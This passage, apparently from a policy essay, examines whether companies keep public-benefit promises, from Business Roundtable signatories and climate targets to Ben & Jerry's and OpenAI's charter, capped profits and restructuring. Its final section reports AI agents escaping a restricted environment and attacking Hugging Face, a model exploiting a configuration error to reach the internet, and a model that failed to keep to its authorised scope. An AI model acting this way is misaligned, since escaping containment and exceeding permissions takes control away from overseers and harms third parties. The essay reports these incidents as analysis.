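Parties and companies also face different pressures to keep their promises. A governing party must win re-election every few years, while rivals remind voters of the promises it broke. An AI developer answers mainly to customers, who mostly judge whether its product works, and to employees and investors, who may profit from a broken promise.

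A company can also rewrite its promises before it has to keep them. Syriza couldn't change the programme people had voted for in January 2015, so everyone could compare it with what Tsipras signed in July.

Defeat is also less final for a party than for an AI developer. The Liberal Democrats lost most of their seats in 2015 and had recovered many of them by 2024, and the German Greens returned to government in 2021 after 16 years in opposition. A developer that falls behind may lose its best researchers and its access to capital within months, and another company may buy what is left. Its leaders therefore have more reason than party officials to put survival first, and they can justify this to themselves on the grounds that a bankrupt developer can't protect anyone.

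In one respect, companies are better placed than political parties to keep their word. The English judge who heard the scholarship case couldn't hold Blair's government to its campaign promise, but courts do enforce contracts, and a company can give outsiders legal rights that its managers can't take back on their own. A party has few similar ways to convince voters that it will keep its promises.

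## Have companies and charities in other industries kept their public-benefit promises?

Most companies that promise to serve the public give outsiders no legal rights. They sign a declaration, join a voluntary programme or set themselves a target. A few also give some power to people who don't answer to shareholders. Researchers have followed companies of both kinds and, in several cases, compared them with similar companies that made no promise. We need that comparison to tell whether a promise predicts conduct.

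### A declaration by 181 chief executives

The Business Roundtable, a lobby group for the heads of large American companies, used to hold that corporations exist mainly for their shareholders. In August 2019, 181 chief executives signed a new statement declaring "a fundamental commitment to all of our stakeholders" (reproduced in The Lipton Archive, 2019). These stakeholders include customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. The statement is a mission commitment rather than a specific one, so nobody could score it as kept or broken, but researchers could still check whether companies that signed it behaved differently from those that didn't.

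Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2024), in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, found that the signatories broke environmental and labor laws more often than their peers, emitted more carbon and relied more on government subsidies. They found no evidence that signatories had put stakeholders first before signing, or that they began to afterwards. Size may explain part of the gap with peers, because Roundtable members are among the largest companies in America and inspectors have more chances to find violations at a company with more factories. But size doesn't easily explain the lack of improvement after signing.

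Governance documents suggest that few of the companies that signed the Business Roundtable's 2019 statement on corporate purpose expected to change anything. Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022), in *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, reviewed the documents of more than 100 signatories. Many had updated their guidelines since signing, but most of those kept language that put shareholders first. The companies also continued to pay directors in ways that tied their wealth to the share price. When shareholders formally asked companies how they would carry out the statement, most replied that it didn't require them to change.

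SFOF (2024), an association of American state finance officials that opposes the declaration, cites academics' finding that 47 of the 48 companies that disclosed the information had signed without board approval. Bebchuk and Tallarita (2021) thought this revealing, since chief executives commonly take important decisions to the board. The lack of approval would make sense if the companies already looked after their stakeholders, because the boards would have had nothing to approve, but that explanation is hard to reconcile with the signatories' record of violations before 2019.

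Dammann and Lawrence (2024) reached a more favorable conclusion. Signatories were slightly more likely than other public companies to end their business in Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. They also had better ESG scores (private ratings of a company's environmental, social and governance record), both when they signed and later. Leaving Russia is some evidence because it was a visible act that nobody had in mind in 2019, but the difference was small, and companies with famous brands also had commercial reasons to leave. The value of the ESG scores depends on whether raters measure what companies do or what they announce.

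### The chemical industry's code

In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By the end of the decade, the American chemical industry's trade association had launched Responsible Care, a programme that required members to follow codes on pollution, safety and dealings with neighbours. At first, no outsider checked whether members complied, and the programme had no explicit penalties for those that didn't.

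In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox compared how quickly members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme and other chemical companies reduced their toxic emissions. Members did not improve faster than non-members and seem to have improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that an industry has difficulty regulating itself effectively without explicit sanctions, because some companies will use the programme's good name without doing what it requires.

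Lenox told the Duke Chronicle (2002) that the industry as a whole had been cleaning up, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. A member whose pollution fell every year could truthfully say that it had lived up to the code, although it would probably have improved just as much without it. The same could happen with an AI developer that promises more safety research while every large developer is doing more of it.

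The programme may also have attracted companies with poor records. Jennifer Nash pointed out that trade associations adopted environmental codes only in industries that the public thought unsafe or untrustworthy. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, listed adverse selection among the problems such programmes face. Here, that means the companies with the worst records are especially keen to join because they gain the most from sharing a good reputation. In the earlier numerical example, sincere founders were more likely than insincere ones to state a mission. The reverse could be true of a programme like this, and a promise would then be a reason to expect slightly worse conduct.

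Responding to critics, an industry spokesman told the Duke Chronicle that the industry had replaced its old codes with a modern management system and added a mandatory security programme that third parties would verify. King and Lenox studied the industry under the old codes, without outside checks, so their results don't show that the later version failed too.

### Climate targets that fell due in 2020

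A target for cutting greenhouse gas emissions is much more specific than a declaration or a code because it has a number and a date. Many companies had chosen 2020. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) used a database of self-reported climate data to check what happened to the targets of 1,041 companies.

Researchers found that 633 companies had met their climate targets, 88 had missed them, and the other 320 had stopped reporting on them before the results were due. Finnair, Finland's national airline, is one example of a company that stopped reporting. According to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025), when 2020 arrived, Finnair's financial statements didn't mention its target for that year, and the company had set new ones for 2025 and 2045.

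The success rate depends mostly on how we count the 320 companies that stopped reporting on their targets. Jiang and colleagues could estimate outcomes for those that had promised to cut their total emissions, rather than their emissions per unit of output, and 63% of these would have missed their targets. The middle row below assumes the same rate for all 320.

| Treatment of the 320 companies that stopped reporting | Companies that met their targets |
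|---|---|
| Leave them out | 633 of 721 (88%) |
| Assume that 63% of them missed | About 751 of 1,041 (72%) |
| Count them all as broken promises | 633 of 1,041 (61%) |

The 61% success rate may be too high, because the companies judged their own success, and the researchers counted a company as successful even if it met one target and quietly dropped another. On the other hand, some of the 320 companies that stopped reporting had replaced their target with a more ambitious one, and the 320 as a group had cut emissions about as much as the companies that succeeded. The pandemic doesn't explain much of why they stopped, because only 15% of them did so in 2020.

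Few people noticed the failures. Of the 88 companies that missed their targets, three received press coverage for doing so. The researchers found sustainability reports for 78 of them, and only 26 of those acknowledged the failure. Announcing a target had improved the tone of a company's press coverage and its environmental ratings, but missing it had, on average, no significant effect on either, on the share price or on the number of environmental proposals from shareholders. In the rule V + C > G, C was therefore close to zero for these companies.

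The exceptions were FedEx and Kraft Heinz, which acknowledged in their reports that they had missed their targets. The news made headlines, and over roughly the next two weeks FedEx's shares did about 4% worse than expected and Kraft Heinz's about 6% worse. Both companies received environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Two cases are too few to show that the headlines made the shares do worse, but a manager who compared these companies with those that kept quiet would probably conclude that admitting failure is a mistake.

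The findings on ratings also weaken part of Dammann and Lawrence's case. The scores they used grew out of one of the two sets of ratings that improved when companies announced targets. If raters reward announcements and overlook results, companies that sign declarations may score well partly because they are good at making announcements.

Jiang and colleagues mostly compared companies that had targets with each other, so their study is better evidence of whether companies kept their promises than of whether the promises predicted anything. They also report that companies with 2020 targets were worth more and had better environmental records than others in the database. Companies that set targets later had worse records. The researchers suggest that these companies had seen how little happened to those that missed their targets. If so, a target was reasonable evidence of a company's character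 when few companies had one, but weaker evidence once everyone knew that missing a target had few consequences.

Rajgopal told Columbia Business School that until someone can enforce such commitments, the best hope is customers, citing the boycotts of Nike over child labor. Those customers could act because reporters had revealed what was happening in the factories. An AI developer's customers would also need someone to tell them if it skipped a safety test.

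### When a nonprofit becomes a business

If an organisation's public-benefit mission depends on its legal form, we should see the organisation change after it starts paying out profits. American hospitals are a good test, because hundreds have converted from nonprofit to for-profit ownership.

*Association Between Hospital Conversions to For-Profit Status and Clinical and Economic Outcomes* (Joynt, Orav and Jha, 2014) compared 237 hospitals that became for-profit between 2003 and 2010 with 631 similar hospitals that didn't. Profit margins rose by 2.2 percentage points at the converted hospitals and 0.4 points at the others. Death rates among patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, didn't worsen at the converted hospitals compared with the others, and standard measures of care improved by about the same amount in both groups. The converted hospitals also didn't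 start treating a smaller share of poor, Black or Hispanic patients.

So there was no mission drift on these measures. The nonprofit hospitals may never have behaved very differently from businesses, which would have left little for conversion to change. Or inspectors, insurers and doctors' professional standards may have protected patients regardless of who owned the hospital. Both explanations fit Glaeser and Shleifer's theory, in which the nonprofit form matters most when nobody else can verify quality. However, the study didn't measure everything a charity might promise. A hospital could raise its prices for privately insured patients or close an unprofitable psychiatric ward without affecting any of these results.

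Many microfinance charities, which began by lending small sums to people in poor countries whom banks turned away, later became commercial lenders. Critics expected them to drift towards richer customers, because one large loan costs less to manage than ten small ones. Mersland and Strøm (2010), in *Microfinance Mission Drift?*, tested this with 11 years of data on several hundred lenders worldwide, using average loan size as a rough measure of how poor the customers were. They found that, across the industry, the average loan had not grown, and lenders had not moved towards cities or away from lending to groups.

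Mersland and Strøm did find some support for the critics. Lenders with rising profits or high costs tended to make larger loans. They concluded that a lender could avoid drifting away from the poor by becoming more efficient. But they studied only lenders that rating agencies had assessed, and a lender that had abandoned the poor might not have sought a rating as a microfinance institution. The industry's average may therefore look better than it was.

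Loan size also doesn't capture what angered people most about Compartamos, which started as a Mexican charity in 1990 and became a for-profit company in 2000. In April 2007, its owners sold about 30% of its shares for more than $400 million. The company was then worth roughly $1.5 billion, and its original investors had put in about $6 million. Its borrowers, nearly all of them poor women, were paying more than 80% interest a year. Muhammad Yunus, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for his microfinance work in Bangladesh, said that lenders like this had become the moneylenders they were supposed to replace.

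Compartamos's defenders replied that very small loans are expensive to manage and that profits had paid for growth. It went from about 60,000 borrowers in 2000 to more than 600,000 by the end of 2006, and much of the money from the sale went to nonprofit and public investors, who could spend it on other projects. *Microcredit Impacts* (Angelucci, Karlan and Zinman, 2015) reports a later experiment in which Compartamos began lending in some randomly chosen areas of northern Mexico and not in others. Access to the loans had modest benefits but didn't transform lives, and there was little evidence of harm.

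Compartamos kept its promise if its mission is measured by whom it served, but not if it is measured by how much of the benefit the borrowers received. The promise to serve the poor didn't specify a price, and the managers and investors who later set the price were about to own shares worth a fortune. A promise that AI will "benefit humanity" also doesn't specify a price or what share of the benefit the developer may keep.

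### Ben & Jerry's and its independent board

Ben & Jerry's, the Vermont ice cream maker known for its left-wing politics, tried a stronger approach when the food giant Unilever bought it in 2000. The two companies signed contracts that put an independent board in charge of the brand's social mission. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) traces what happened to this arrangement.

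Unilever filled two of the board's eleven seats. The nine independent directors chose their own successors, so Unilever could not simply vote them out. They had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and could block uses of the trademark that they reasonably judged harmful to the brand's integrity. Unilever kept control of finance and operations and appointed the chief executive, who ran the company day to day and had authority over its staff.

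For about twenty years, the two sides kept their disagreements private. According to the board, the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, in 2008. The board objected that this would devastate the local economy, and Unilever kept the factory open. If that account is right, the board changed Unilever's conduct, which a mission statement alone might not have done. But the account comes from a complaint the board's lawyers later filed in court, so it may exaggerate the board's influence.

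In May 2021 Ben & Jerry's board apparently decided that selling ice cream in the West Bank was inconsistent with the integrity of the brand, and in July the company announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Unilever had objected to the announcement. Against the board's wishes, the chief executive added a line saying Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The board had the right to define the mission, but it did not control the people who ran the website.

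At least half a dozen American states told their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities under laws against investing in companies that boycott Israel. New York's state fund alone held $111 million of Unilever's shares. In June 2022 Unilever settled a lawsuit from the licensee by giving him the permanent right to sell Ben & Jerry's ice cream in Israel and the West Bank under its Hebrew and Arabic names. Ben & Jerry's board sued Unilever, settled, and sued again in 2024.

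Unilever then got rid of the problem by moving its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, which listed its shares in December 2025. Magnum limited Ben & Jerry's directors to nine years of service, which disqualified the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. Just Food reports that the chief executive, Jochanan Senf, described the new rules as improvements. The remaining independent directors resigned because they refused to sign Magnum's code of conduct. Three new independent directors joined in 2026. According to ESG Post's *Ben & Jerry’s appoints three independent directors to strengthen social mission governance*, the search considered candidates' social expertise and commitment to the company's values.

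The former directors are challenging their removal, but in August 2026 a federal judge dismissed major parts of the lawsuit against Unilever, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). Co-founder Jerry Greenfield had already resigned in protest. His co-founder, Ben Cohen, told Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, that the dispute was about whether the company would "continue to take stands that not everybody agrees with".

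Fried and Reiter blame the Ben & Jerry's board. They see a risk that independent directors will do too much, besides scholars' usual worry that they will be too weak to resist investors, because such directors answer to nobody and have no incentive to pursue the mission sensibly. They think the Ben & Jerry's directors caused "double trouble" by hurting Unilever's investors and achieving the opposite of what they wanted, since the licensee can now sell in the West Bank for as long as he likes.

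The second half of this argument is more convincing than the first. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the announcement, but it also published disappointing results that week, and the headline of the news report that Fried and Reiter cite attributed the fall to rising commodity prices. They also argue that the board went beyond the company's historical mission, which had focused on matters like sustainable farming and philanthropy. That is debatable too, because the articles of incorporation describe a mission to "eliminate injustices" in local, national and international communities, although the articles also call the mission "nonpartisan", which supports Fried and Reiter's view. Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

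Others blame the owner, Magnum. An article in Fortune (2026) accuses it of breaking its promise to manage its brands responsibly and argues that customers and investors notice when a company abandons what made it worth buying. On this view, the board did its job, but a parent company with enough money and lawyers can eventually get around a board it agreed to obey.

The board may have chosen the wrong issue to fight over, and the owner may also have broken its word. Either way, the structure didn't produce the conduct the board wanted once the disagreement became serious.

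Fried and Reiter see a similar failure at OpenAI, where directors tried to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023 and most of them left instead. They suggest that Anthropic has so far avoided such a failure perhaps because a large enough majority of its shareholders can remove the people who guard its mission, though they accept that this also makes those people less able to protect the public. They count only these three companies where people whom investors didn't choose could override investors for a mission sharply at odds with profit. Three companies are too few to show that such arrangements usually fail, particularly since one arrangement lasted two decades without an open conflict.

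### Danish companies that belong to foundations

A different arrangement has worked for much longer in Denmark, where foundations control several of the largest companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. The founder or his family gives a controlling stake to a foundation and can't take it back. The foundation has no owners, a public authority supervises it, and its charter usually requires it to look after the company and give money to good causes.

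*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared foundation-owned companies with other Danish companies. Foundations kept their stakes for much longer than other owners. Their companies replaced managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. This is good evidence that a founder can bind a company for generations, but weaker evidence that foundation ownership *causes* a company to last, because founders presumably give foundations companies that are already successful.

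Novo Nordisk is also weak evidence of what happens when money and mission conflict. Fried and Reiter leave it out of their group of three because its foundation's mission is closely aligned with investors' interests. The foundation needs a profitable company to pay for its research grants. In October 2025, after Novo Nordisk had lost ground to its American rival Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs, the foundation forced out most of the company's independent directors because it thought they were changing the company too slowly. The foundation had the power to overrule the board, but it used that power to make the company more competitive. It would be much harder for a foundation to make an AI developer fall behind its rivals for the sake of safety.

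### Why some promises held

The mission lasted longest where it rarely conflicted with profit, as in the Danish companies. Ben & Jerry's is more informative because one board, with the same legal powers, faced a small conflict and then a large one. Unilever gave way over keeping a factory open, which cost it some money, but not over the boycott, which threatened its relations with several American states and the Israeli authorities. We would expect this from the rule V + C > G, since the contracts raised the cost of breaking the promise, but not by enough for a dispute of that size. Anyone judging the arrangement in 2020 by its twenty quiet years would have been too confident in it.

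Outside attention also seems to help. Jiang and colleagues found that companies whose emissions were in the news more often were more likely to meet their targets and less likely to let them disappear. Both failure and disappearance were rarer in countries with a freer press. The attention may not have caused this, because companies that expect to succeed may also seek publicity. But the pattern also fits hospitals, which inspectors and insurers watch closely and which showed no measurable decline after losing their nonprofit status, and the early Responsible Care programme, which had no outside checks and no detectable benefit.

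Attention can backfire when companies can escape it by withdrawing their promises. In countries that required environmental disclosure or charged companies for their carbon emissions, fewer companies met their targets, mainly because more of the targets disappeared. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure decided that dropping a target would hurt them less than missing it. A rule that punishes missed targets should therefore also require companies to report on every target they have announced until its date has passed.

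The power to change the rules mattered more than the powers the rules granted. The Ben & Jerry's directors could choose their own successors, but this helped them little once Magnum had changed who was eligible to serve. Even if the courts eventually decide that Magnum had no right to do this, the directors will have lost their seats for months or years. By contrast, a Danish founder and his heirs give up the power to reverse his decision. The first thing to check in a developer's safeguards is therefore who can amend them.

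Several of these results could reflect which companies chose to make promises, rather than the effect of the promises. Companies that set early climate targets were already greener than average, while the Roundtable's signatories already had worse records than their peers. Chemical companies adopted their code because the public distrusted them, and much of the public distrusts AI developers too. So we can't assume that the developers making the grandest promises are either the most or the least responsible.

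Raghunandan and Rajgopal could roughly separate selection from the effect of signing because the signatories had years of conduct on record before they signed. The same approach won't work for a company that has had its mission since its founding, as OpenAI and Anthropic have, because it has no earlier conduct to compare.

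## Did OpenAI keep to its charter as it grew?

OpenAI made commitments first as a laboratory funded by donations and later as a company with $10 billion in quarterly revenue, so we can see which promises lasted as it had more to gain from breaking them. We can't compare its behavior before and after it adopted its mission, because it has had one since it was founded.

### The open laboratory of 2015

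Sam Altman, Elon Musk and several researchers founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. Google employed many of the field's leading researchers, and OpenAI had to offer more than money to recruit some of them. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, wrote in The Conversation that OpenAI's original purpose was to benefit society by making its findings public and royalty-free. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reviewed the mission statements in OpenAI's tax filings. In its filings for 2016 and 2017, OpenAI said it wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way".

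The founders didn't expect OpenAI's openness to last. In January 2016, a few weeks after the launch, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever told Musk and the others that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building powerful AI. He wrote that the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit, and that sharing all the science was a good recruiting strategy in the meantime. Musk agreed. OpenAI published these emails in 2024. A researcher who joined because of the promise of openness would have found it kept for the next few years, but the founders planned to share less after that.

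OpenAI was more candid in 2018, when it wrote in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. It also dropped the sentence about openly sharing plans from its tax filing for that year. In 2019 it held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for several months because it feared misuse. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) calls that worry misplaced.

By March 2023, OpenAI faced different pressures. ChatGPT was a hit, Google was rushing to release a competitor, and Microsoft had invested billions. When OpenAI released GPT-4 that month, it didn't disclose the model's size or how it was trained, citing both competition and safety. OpenAI had said in its charter that it would publish less, but it hadn't given competition as a reason. It didn't abandon openness entirely, and in August 2025 it released two capable models that anyone could download for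 free.

### What OpenAI promised in 2018

OpenAI published its charter in April 2018, two months after Musk left its board. At the time, OpenAI was short of money and well behind Google's laboratory DeepMind. In the charter, it declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", which sounds like a legal obligation but doesn't specify which decisions would violate it.

OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a rival and help it instead is much more specific. It applies if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project will succeed within two years. OpenAI said it would work out the details case by case.

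When OpenAI made this promise in 2018, it was a small laboratory and would have given up little by helping a rival that was ahead. In 2026 it would have to give up a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The situation the promise described is also no longer far-fetched. Anthropic, which presents itself as the safety-conscious developer, has overtaken OpenAI in sales, though higher sales don't show that it is close to AGI. OpenAI has never announced that any project met the conditions, so the promise remains untested.

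There are some signs that OpenAI has become less committed to its charter's promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. The principles that Altman published in April 2026 don't include this promise. He wrote instead that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. He didn't say what would trigger this collaboration or promise that OpenAI would stop competing. In the same post he promised to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but he didn't explain why the clause was missing.

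Still, OpenAI hasn't withdrawn the clause. The charter was on its website, unchanged, in August 2026, and its 2025 agreement with California's attorney general requires the new company to adopt the charter. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by former OpenAI employees, academics and others who opposed the restructuring, has asked OpenAI to confirm that it is still committed to the clause and to explain how it would carry it out. An answer would be useful, because a company that meant to keep the promise would presumably have worked out some of the details by now.

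### A limit on what investors could earn

Altman said in 2017 that OpenAI was a nonprofit because "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders," a statement that Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* later used against him. But emails OpenAI published show that he, Musk and others were already discussing a for-profit arm that year because they thought they would need billions of dollars a year. Donors had given far less than that.

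In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. It capped investors' returns, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. By Ebrahim's account, Microsoft initially invested $1 billion, accepted a cap of 100 times that sum, or $100 billion, and got no seat on the nonprofit's board.

Very few investments return 100 times the money, so a cap at that level was a small concession for investors, and for founders who expected ordinary success. The cap would matter only if OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in history, and agreeing to it in advance was weak evidence of how OpenAI would behave if that happened.

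### A fifth of its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this problem over the next four years.

The promise covered only a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had "up to that point", so it should have become easier to keep as the company grew. If OpenAI's computing power tripled every year, to use an invented figure, it would have 27 times as much by July 2026 as in 2023, and a fifth of the 2023 amount would be only 0.7% of the total. The promise was hardest to keep at the beginning, when OpenAI also needed chips to serve ChatGPT's users and train its next models.

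OpenAI appears not to have given Leike's safety team the share of computing power it had promised before dissolving the team. Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had become a lower priority than products. Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work elsewhere in the company. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received its promised share and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests.

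Most of this evidence comes from people who left unhappy, but Leike was in a position to know. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance, was also critical, saying he had "lost trust in OpenAI leadership", according to *OpenAI 2024-2025* (digidai, 2026). OpenAI could argue that safety research across the company will have used the promised amount by July 2027, when the four years end. No public figures show whether it is on course to do so.

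### The attempt to dismiss Altman

Before the crisis of November 2023, OpenAI pointed to its nonprofit board as the reason outsiders could trust it. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published that February, described a structure in which the nonprofit could override commercial interests and cancel the company's obligations to shareholders if safety required it. In June, Altman told an interviewer that the board could fire him and that this was important.

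On 17 November the board fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The New Yorker has since confirmed that Sutskever, also a director, had assembled seventy pages of internal messages to show why Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, shouldn't run the company. thezvi's *OpenAI #16* relays this from the magazine's reporting, along with an account of Altman setting up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" at his house.

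The board gave the public few details about why it had dismissed Altman. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at around $86 billion, and the deal might have collapsed without him. Altman returned within five days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him, including Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board.

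Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist in May 2024 that their experience showed AI companies can't reliably govern themselves under pressure to make a profit. Toner also said that Altman had withheld information from the board and given it inaccurate accounts of the company's safety processes. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined the board after the crisis, replied that a law firm had reviewed Altman's dismissal and found that it resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm also concluded that Altman's conduct hadn't required his removal.

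If the review was right, the crisis wasn't a direct contest between safety and profit, and the staff may have backed Altman because they thought the board had behaved badly. But the crisis still showed that the board couldn't enforce its decision without more support from employees and investors, even though its legal powers were the same before and after. The directors believed they were removing a chief executive for dishonesty. If a board can't do that, it would probably find it even harder to remove him for releasing a profitable model too early.

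### The new company of October 2025

In late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion. According to Ebrahim, the money would convert to debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional business in which investors could own shares with no cap on profits. OpenAI proposed a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control, then dropped that part after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

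The version of the restructuring completed in October 2025 turned the business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control of it. The foundation received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. Two months later, the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment.

The foundation still appoints all the company's directors and can remove them, however few shares it owns, so Ebrahim overstated the loss in concluding that the nonprofit had in effect given up nearly three-quarters of its control. It did, however, give up the cap on investors' returns. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) put the foundation's assets at roughly $130 billion, which implies that Microsoft's stake was worth around ten times the $13.8 billion it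 had invested. On those numbers, at least, OpenAI removed the cap before it had reduced anyone's earnings, but at a time when investors could imagine that it would.

Whether the public lost by the exchange depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the old caps would have allowed all investors together to take $1 trillion, with the rest going to the nonprofit. If OpenAI pays out $1 trillion in total, the nonprofit gets $260 billion from a 26% stake, but would have received nothing under the caps. If OpenAI pays out $5 trillion, the nonprofit gets $1.3 trillion from its stake, but would have received $4 trillion under the caps. It gets the same amount under either arrangement if the total is about $1.35 trillion. The nonprofit therefore does better under the new arrangement if OpenAI's success is large but ordinary, and much worse if it is extreme, which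 is the case the caps were meant for.

In its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, which opposed the restructuring, called the result inherently contrary to the charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the original plan.

The *OpenAI Report Card*, published a year later, was harsher. Its publisher had written to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in May 2026 about conflicts of interest on OpenAI's boards, which suggests, but doesn't confirm, that it was EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California civic groups. Economic Security Project says the coalition helped push Bonta to investigate OpenAI. On control, the report card concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements but not their intent. Nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. OpenAI appointed the second of the two who don't, the AI safety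 researcher Paul Christiano, in September 2026, about six weeks before its deadline.

The *OpenAI Report Card* is also relevant to the charter's promise to "always diligently act to minimize conflicts of interest". About two months after the agreement with California, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chipmaker in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all owned shares. Altman has more than $2 billion invested in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI. Russell reports in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that EyesOnOpenAI has asked Bonta to look into the contract.

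An organisation working hard to minimise conflicts of interest would probably have fewer of them by now. These holdings don't prove that anyone steered a contract towards his own investments, though. OpenAI has to get chips from somebody, and directors can stay out of decisions that affect them personally.

### How much does the word "safely" matter?

Gioino counted six changes to OpenAI's mission statement in nine years of tax filings. Willison (2026) points out in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* that the IRS can use this statement to judge whether a charity still deserves its tax exemption, so it has some legal weight.

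In its filings for 2022 and 2023, OpenAI described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the filing for 2024, which came out in November 2025, it changed this to "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Ebrahim, who drew attention to the change, thinks it signals that OpenAI now ranks profits above product safety. He also expects it to be harder to hold the two boards accountable for safety when neither organisation's mission mentions it.

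Gioino quotes OpenAI's reply that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal". The history partly supports this. OpenAI had used nearly the same short wording in its charter since 2018, and it also appears in the nonprofit's articles of incorporation. Gioino writes that "safely" had been in every earlier filing, but her own list shows it only in those for 2022 and 2023. Filings before 2022 contained the phrase "safe AI technology", so the 2024 filing was the first with no reference to safety. OpenAI still promises safety elsewhere. Its *Built for broad benefit*, for example, says that powerful systems must remain safe and subject to human control.

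The other deletion is probably more informative. Every year from 2016 to 2023, OpenAI told the tax authority that it was not constrained by a need to generate financial return. For the last five of those years, it had investors who expected a return. OpenAI dropped the claim in a form that became public a month after the restructuring. Anyone watching the mission statement for a warning would have received it too late, because OpenAI changed the wording only after it had changed its business.

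### Did the mission require this much money?

OpenAI's main defence against these criticisms is that it couldn't have pursued its mission without enormous amounts of capital. It was already making this argument in its 2018 charter, a year before the for-profit subsidiary existed. OpenAI wrote there that it expected to "marshal substantial resources" and that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI, because policy work and safety advocacy alone wouldn't be enough. When it proposed the restructuring in December 2024, it said that it needed more capital than it had imagined and that investors at this scale wanted conventional shares. In April 2026, Altman similarly wrote that buying huge amounts of computing power while revenue is relatively small may "look weird" but follows from a belief in universal prosperity.

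Much of this is plausible, since no laboratory has trained a leading model on donations alone, and a small OpenAI would have had little influence over how larger companies built their models. The terms of the $6.6 billion round also confirm that investors demanded the end of the cap.

But if more capital always serves the mission, OpenAI can justify any concession to investors, including the removal of rules meant to protect the mission. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* similarly complains that the April principles double as a justification for OpenAI's business decisions. The charter also says that OpenAI would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve a good outcome, so it needs hundreds of billions of dollars only if it has to be one of the winners itself. OpenAI rarely mentions that provision in this context.

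In the rule V + C > G + W, W is the value a developer places on winning for humanity's sake. OpenAI's history suggests that W is large. Its leaders said as early as 2018 that the mission required growth, so outsiders who took the mission as a sign that OpenAI would resist commercial growth misread it.

### The pauses and the shelved model of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI slowed its work several times, at some disadvantage to itself. On 21 July it disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their restricted environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In August it paused some training and testing of its next model, Astra, which it thought might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. Axios reported that OpenAI had also suspended for two weeks the training that prepared its latest models for release. OpenAI restarted its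 largest training run on 28 August and began releasing Astra in early September.

On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI said it had contained the incident, and it paused training of its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to try to break out of its systems and repaired the weaknesses they found. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of an improved model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because in internal tests it didn't reliably keep to what it was authorised to do.

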